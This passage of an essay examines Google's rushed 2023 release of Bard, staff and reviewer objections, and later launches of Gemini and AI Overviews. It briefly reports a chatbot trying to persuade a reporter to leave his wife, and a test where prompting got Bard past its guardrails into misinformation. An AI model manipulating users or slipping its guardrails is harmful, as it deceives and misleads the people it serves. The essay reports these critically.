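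Google and its employees explained the word "experiment" differently. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had decided the public might forgive new products' shortcomings if the company called them experiments. Google told the Times that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debates over its risks. Those debates may explain why Google limited access. They explain the label less convincingly if Google meant the March evaluation, because Krawczyk was already calling Bard an experiment at the all-hands meeting on 2 March. The label was also Gennai's reason for saying that reviewers shouldn't advise on whether to go ahead.

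### The case for releasing Bard

Starting with a waitlist in two countries let Google look for problems before most people had access. It had also promised more training and stronger guardrails after the evaluation, so the public may have received a better chatbot than the one employees had complained about. Some people at Google told Bloomberg that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

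An early outside test partly supports them. *Google's AI-powered Bard is put to the test* (Liedtke, 2023) described several hours an Associated Press reporter spent with the chatbot less than a week after its release. Bard was mostly tame and often warned that it could make mistakes. Microsoft's chatbot, by contrast, had likened another AP reporter to Hitler and tried to persuade a Times reporter to divorce his wife.

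But Bard also got Liedtke's university wrong and invented jobs for him at three newspapers. In one draft of a story about Elizabeth Holmes, founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, it wrote that a jury had convicted her of every charge, although the jury had convicted her on four counts and acquitted her on four others. Bard behaved better than its rival but was still unreliable about facts, one of the reviewers' main worries.

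In early April, Fortune's *With the right prompts Google’s Bard can easily jump its guardrails* (2023) reported on a test in which Bard's guardrails also failed to stop it from producing misinformation on about eight in ten topics. The testers were trying to get misinformation, so ordinary users would presumably see it less often, but people who want to spread misinformation would be trying as well.

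Google's other main argument was that it needed public feedback. Hsiao and Collins called this "the next critical step" in improving Bard, and some employees had long wanted to release new technology early so that it would improve faster. Members of the public ask questions that even 80,000 employees testing Bard wouldn't think of. But users can report only the mistakes they notice. Liedtke could correct what Bard said about his own career, but a new diver might not know that Bard's safety advice was wrong. The same argument would also apply to a much worse chatbot, so it doesn't show that Bard was good enough in March.

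The disclaimer has a similar problem because it warned users that Bard could be wrong without identifying which answers to distrust. Percy Liang, a Stanford professor, told the Post that the small print on ChatGPT didn't make its limitations clear. Bard's frequent warnings about itself may have helped more. The Post also pointed out that when a company has billions of users, even a small experiment can affect millions of people.

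Microsoft also released a chatbot over employees' objections. According to the Times, ethicists and other employees there had raised similar concerns ten months before the March evaluation. In March, Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. ChatGPT already had an estimated 100 million monthly users, so withholding Bard wouldn't have kept people away from chatbots that made things up. This weakens the claim that Google exposed the public to a new danger, but it doesn't address the concerns of employees who thought Bard needed more work or who worried about attaching Google's name to it.

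Gaurav Nemade, the former product manager who had seen Google refuse to release Meena, told Bloomberg that he saw "some positive changes" from the code red. Another former employee said that before the code red, engineers often had trouble getting access to Google's most advanced models and tried out ideas on other companies' models instead.

### Complaints that Google discouraged dissent

Some people who spoke to Bloomberg said that Google had told its safety and ethics staff not to obstruct or try to kill generative AI tools. Ethics employees said speaking up had become futile. Google had pledged in 2021 to double its AI ethics team, but its responsible AI team lost at least three people in the January layoffs, including the head of governance and programs.

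Several employees also objected to new community guidelines for mailing lists and other internal channels where staff had once aired their doubts. Google presented the guidelines as a way to reduce toxicity, but these employees thought the company was policing speech. Google also kept the teams working on AI features apart from one another, which made it hard for ordinary employees to see what the company was building.

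In February, Jeff Dean told researchers at a meeting that Google would now share papers only after it had turned the work into products, the Post reported. He said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers, and many employees watching responded with approving emoji. Some researchers worried that the company could use the policy to bury controversial research, as they believed it had tried to do with Timnit Gebru's paper.

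Brian Gabriel, a Google spokesman, told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was continuing to invest in the teams that applied its AI principles. His published reply didn't address the claims that Google had told staff not to obstruct products or had restricted what they could say. In a later statement to US senators, Doshi, a Google official, wrote that the company had "significantly expanded" its "reviews of early-stage AI efforts". This doesn't settle the claims either, because Google could have conducted more reviews while giving reviewers less influence.

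Employees could still criticise Bard in front of their colleagues. Thousands of people read the note asking Google not to launch it, and staff voted for hostile questions at the March all-hands meeting. The pressure on ethics staff may have been indirect. Margaret Mitchell, who had left Google two years earlier, told Bloomberg that even without "firm directives" to stop ethical work, the people doing it felt unsupported and would probably do it less well.

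After the release, managers told employees working on the chatbot to move at "Bard speed", according to The Information. The team prepared features in a week that might once have taken three months, and a legal review could start and end in a day. The new pace invigorated some employees and startled others.

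## How Google's leaders later judged the episode, and whether it was repeated

### The "souped-up Civic" and the first remedies

Ten days after Bard's release, Pichai conceded on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork that the chatbot was weaker than its rivals (*Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT*, 2023). He said Google had taken "a souped-up Civic" and put it "in a race with more powerful cars". When the hosts told him that the public's reaction was muted and that some people preferred ChatGPT's answers, he said this didn't surprise him, because Google had chosen one of its smaller models on purpose.

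Pichai described that choice as a precaution, saying Google wanted to see what people asked and improve its safety measures before it connected Bard to a stronger model. In February he had given a different reason, that a small model needed less computing power and could serve more people. Both reasons may be true, but a small model isn't more truthful, so using one did little to protect users from false answers. A larger model wouldn't have solved the problem by itself either, because Google's LaMDA researchers had found that size improved conversation much more than it improved accuracy.

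As Google's first remedy, Pichai promised to move Bard to PaLM, a larger and more capable language model that would be better at reasoning, coding and mathematics. The Decoder reported that an early update improved Bard's logic and maths. This helped Bard compare better with ChatGPT, but the employees who tested it in February had complained about wrong facts and dangerous advice.

When the CBS interviewer Scott Pelley asked Pichai in April whether Bard was hallucinating a lot, Pichai answered that this was "expected" and that nobody in the field had solved the problem, according to Fortune (2023). He thus agreed with the critics that Bard made things up, but unlike them, he thought Google could release a chatbot that did.

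On 20 April 2023 Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and the London-based DeepMind, under DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) called this the company's latest move to keep from falling behind. Hassabis told staff in a note published by Google DeepMind (2023) that they needed to work "with greater speed" and to simplify how they made decisions. He later gave a more practical reason in an interview, saying that even Google didn't have enough computing power for two projects at the frontier (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*).

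The merger was a sensible response to employees who thought Google had fallen behind. It did not specifically address the concerns of those who thought Google had rushed, and faster decisions could leave less time for objections like those of the two reviewers whose advice Google had not followed on Bard.

### What became of the review group

The merged laboratory also took over some ethical reviews. By December 2023, a council inside DeepMind, instead of Jen Gennai's responsible innovation group, was reviewing Gemini, the family of models that Google built to succeed PaLM, according to Dave (2024) in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*.

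In January 2024 Gennai suddenly left her post as the group's leader, and Google split up her team of about 30. Google spokesman Brian Gabriel said that 90 percent of the team had moved to trust and safety, which fights abuse of Google's services, and that the rest would stay where they were. Nobody appears to have lost a job. But some of Dave's sources said Google hadn't told them how it would handle future AI principles reviews, and Gabriel declined to explain.

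There is no evidence that the dispute over Bard caused the split. The group had conducted more than 500 reviews in 2023, and its work on Bard led Google to limit the chatbot's use of personal pronouns so that people would be less inclined to treat it as human. Gabriel argued that the move would strengthen the group's work because trust and safety already had a part in product reviews. That is plausible, since most teams could still choose whether to ask for an AI principles review. But the company no longer had a single well-known group, with its own leader, whose main job was to ask whether a product was fit to release.

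Google kept moving its AI responsibility teams. In April 2024 it announced in *Building for our AI future* that its Responsible AI researchers would join DeepMind to be closer to the people building the models. In August 2026 it was preparing to move a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that staff feared the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks in new models. Gennai's group had been part of global affairs when it reviewed Bard, and some of its members had worried that their work would shift towards protecting Google instead of consumers.

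### The Gemini image generator

Google renamed Bard to Gemini in February 2024. That month, users found that its image generator drew racially diverse Nazis, and some complained that it drew non-white figures when they asked for Viking warriors or the pope. Google stopped the chatbot from making pictures of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*, put the resulting selloff in Alphabet's shares at $90 billion, close to the one-day loss that followed the telescope advertisement.

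Google's reviewers had seen that Imagen, an older image generator, favoured lighter skin. They were right that an image generator could misrepresent race, but Gemini failed in the opposite direction. Google explained that it had tuned Gemini's generator to show a range of people and hadn't allowed for requests where a range made no sense. A test that checked only for variety would have passed the images of racially diverse Nazis. So Google had paid attention to the reviewers' concern about bias, but then released a remedy that it hadn't tested well enough.

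In early March, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said, "We definitely messed up on the image generation," and blamed it mostly on "not thorough testing". He added that the corrected version did at least 80 percent better on the cases Google had tried, and that any company's text model would produce some strange answers if people tested it deeply. Pichai told staff in a memo that the images had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable". He had been much gentler about Bard, telling employees on the day of its release that they should be proud of their work.

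Brin's explanation is the closest any of Google's leaders has come to accepting the staff's criticism, though he was talking about a different product. A year earlier, a spokesperson had said the telescope error showed the importance of rigorous testing, but by Brin's account Google still wasn't testing thoroughly enough.

### AI Overviews

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above the links in its US search results. Goldman (2025) recalled in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that some of the summaries told people to eat glue and rocks, and that these answers spread quickly online.

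An employee had raised nearly the same problem at the all-hands meeting in March 2023, asking why Google would first apply a language model to search, where people want true information. Jack Krawczyk replied that Bard was not search. Fourteen months later, Google was putting a language model's answers at the top of the search page.

The employee had worried about invented answers, but the model didn't invent this advice. The glue came from an old joke on Reddit and the rocks from an article in The Onion, a satirical newspaper. Google's main remedy for LaMDA's inventions was to have the system look things up, which works only if it can tell a good source from a bad one. Whether an answer was invented or taken from a bad source hardly matters to someone using the search page, because it is wrong either way.

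Employees who tested Bard had also warned that its advice could hurt people. Few readers would have followed a recommendation to eat rocks, so the most famous mistakes were probably not the most dangerous. A plausible error about diving or medicine might do more harm, even though fewer people would joke about it.

Haste is a weaker explanation for the problems with the search summaries than for those with the image generator, because Google had let volunteers try an earlier version of the summaries for about a year, much longer than it had tested Bard. Google kept the feature after the complaints, but limited its use of satire and of forum posts that could mislead people. Both failures suggest that Google was still learning from the public what its own tests had missed. Google had planned to learn this way with Bard, which people had to sign up to use, but the approach is harder to defend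 for a feature that appears in ordinary search results without anyone asking for it.

### What the leaders concede

Google's leaders have since spoken about the period mostly in terms of the years before ChatGPT. At a conference in October 2025, Pichai gave OpenAI credit for releasing a chatbot first. He said that Google's own chatbot still had "a lot of issues" when ChatGPT appeared and that there would have been "a lot of risk" in releasing it then, according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. He said Google hadn't reached the point where people "would have been okay with Google putting out that product". He thought that in a different world Google would have launched it "maybe a few months down the line".

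This defends Google's caution in 2022, but in 2023 the company released Bard sixteen weeks after ChatGPT. Either it had fixed enough of those issues in that time, or it had decided that the public would now tolerate them. Pichai's next remark, that ChatGPT had excited him because he "knew the window had shifted", suggests the second explanation. Employees had similarly told Bloomberg in 2023 that leaders expected people to forgive the faults of an experiment.

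Pichai's "few months" was a guess about what Google would have done without ChatGPT. It can also be read in Google's favour, since ChatGPT didn't bring Bard forward by much if the company would have released a chatbot in the spring of 2023 anyway. But that reading is hard to reconcile with the overturned priorities, the hundred-day deadline and the faster reviews.

Brin was more critical of the company when he spoke at Stanford in December 2025. He said that Google "for sure messed up" by investing too little after its researchers published the Transformer paper in 2017, and that it was "too scared" to bring chatbots to people because they "say dumb things". He called OpenAI's decision to go ahead "a super smart insight", according to the event transcript, Stanford eCorner's *Sergey Brin (Google & Alphabet)* (2025). His remarks suggest that he also rejects the reviewers' reasoning, since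 the risk that Bard would say dumb things was a large part of their case against it.

Later in the same talk, a student asked how young entrepreneurs could avoid earlier mistakes. Brin cited Google Glass, the company's computerised spectacles, which he had introduced with a stunt involving skydivers and airships. He said he had "jumped the gun" by trying to sell the product before it was cheap or polished enough. He explained that once a company raises expectations, it has to deliver by a certain time, whether or not the work is finished. Although Brin didn't draw the comparison, employees had said something very similar about Bard, which Google announced in February with a promise to release it within weeks.

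Hassabis told Fortune in February 2026 that Google had recovered the "shipping culture" of its earlier years and was again taking "calculated risks", while remaining rigorous about what it released. He praised the faster pace but did not say whether Bard had been a well-judged risk.

Jeff Dean, who told staff in December 2022 that Google had more to lose than a start-up, left in August 2026 to found his own company. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dean said a team outside a public company has room to make decisions that aren't purely in its financial interest. He was explaining his departure, not judging Bard, but the remark fits his earlier view that Google's size and position limited what it could do.

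Pichai had a chance to reconsider the Bard launch when he returned to the Hard Fork podcast in May 2026 (*Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work*, 2026). The interviewer mentioned Bard, adding "RIP", and recalled that people had thought Google was catching up. Pichai replied, "Well, that brings back memories," said it felt like "eons ago", and moved on to Google's current models.

In these statements, the leaders don't address the employees' criticism that Google rushed after ChatGPT. They regret having been slow, and when they do regret haste or poor testing, as Brin does, they mean Glass or the Gemini images. None of them has said much more in answer than Pichai did in March 2023, when he replied to the charge of a "knee-jerk reaction" by saying that Google had worked on AI for a long time.

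### Gemini's recovery

The best argument for the leaders' choice is Google's later success. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 to strong results in reasoning, mathematics and coding. Goldman reported that Gemini had reached 650 million monthly users in October, and that at the start of December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" of his own and postponed other projects to improve ChatGPT. Alphabet's shares rose by about 65 percent in 2025.

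Google's leaders mostly attribute the company's recovery to things other than the March release. Brin credits its research, chips and data centres, which it had been building for many years. Hassabis credits the merger, which pooled people and computing power. Google could have had all of these without opening Bard to the public on 21 March. It may well have needed the release too, because it learned from millions of real questions, got back into the habit of releasing products, and might have lost more users and researchers by waiting.

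Google also might not have had to wait long for a better product. In the "Civic" interview, Pichai said a stronger model could be in Bard by the time the podcast came out, ten days after Bard's release. He would answer that Google needed to learn from the weaker model first, and the feedback probably did help. But Google hasn't published anything that shows how much it helped, or whether more employees and trusted testers could have provided it.

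The number of Gemini users and Alphabet's share price also can't show whether Bard was safe enough in 2023. The reviewers said that Bard could cause harm as it was then. A later model that makes fewer mistakes doesn't prove them wrong, and neither does the absence of a known disaster, since risky decisions often turn out well.

Google's position had changed again by August 2026. Its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late. Noam Shazeer, who had returned to help lead Gemini, had left for OpenAI, and Hassabis was moving from chief executive of DeepMind to chairman, Nolan reported. Google did not replace him as chief executive, and DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. In a note to staff that Nolan quoted, Hassabis wrote of "great progress" on new models, including the unreleased Gemini 4. Anyone judging the Bard release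 by Google's fortunes would have called it a mistake in February 2024, a success in December 2025 and perhaps a mistake again in August 2026, although the chatbot Google released in March 2023 had not changed.
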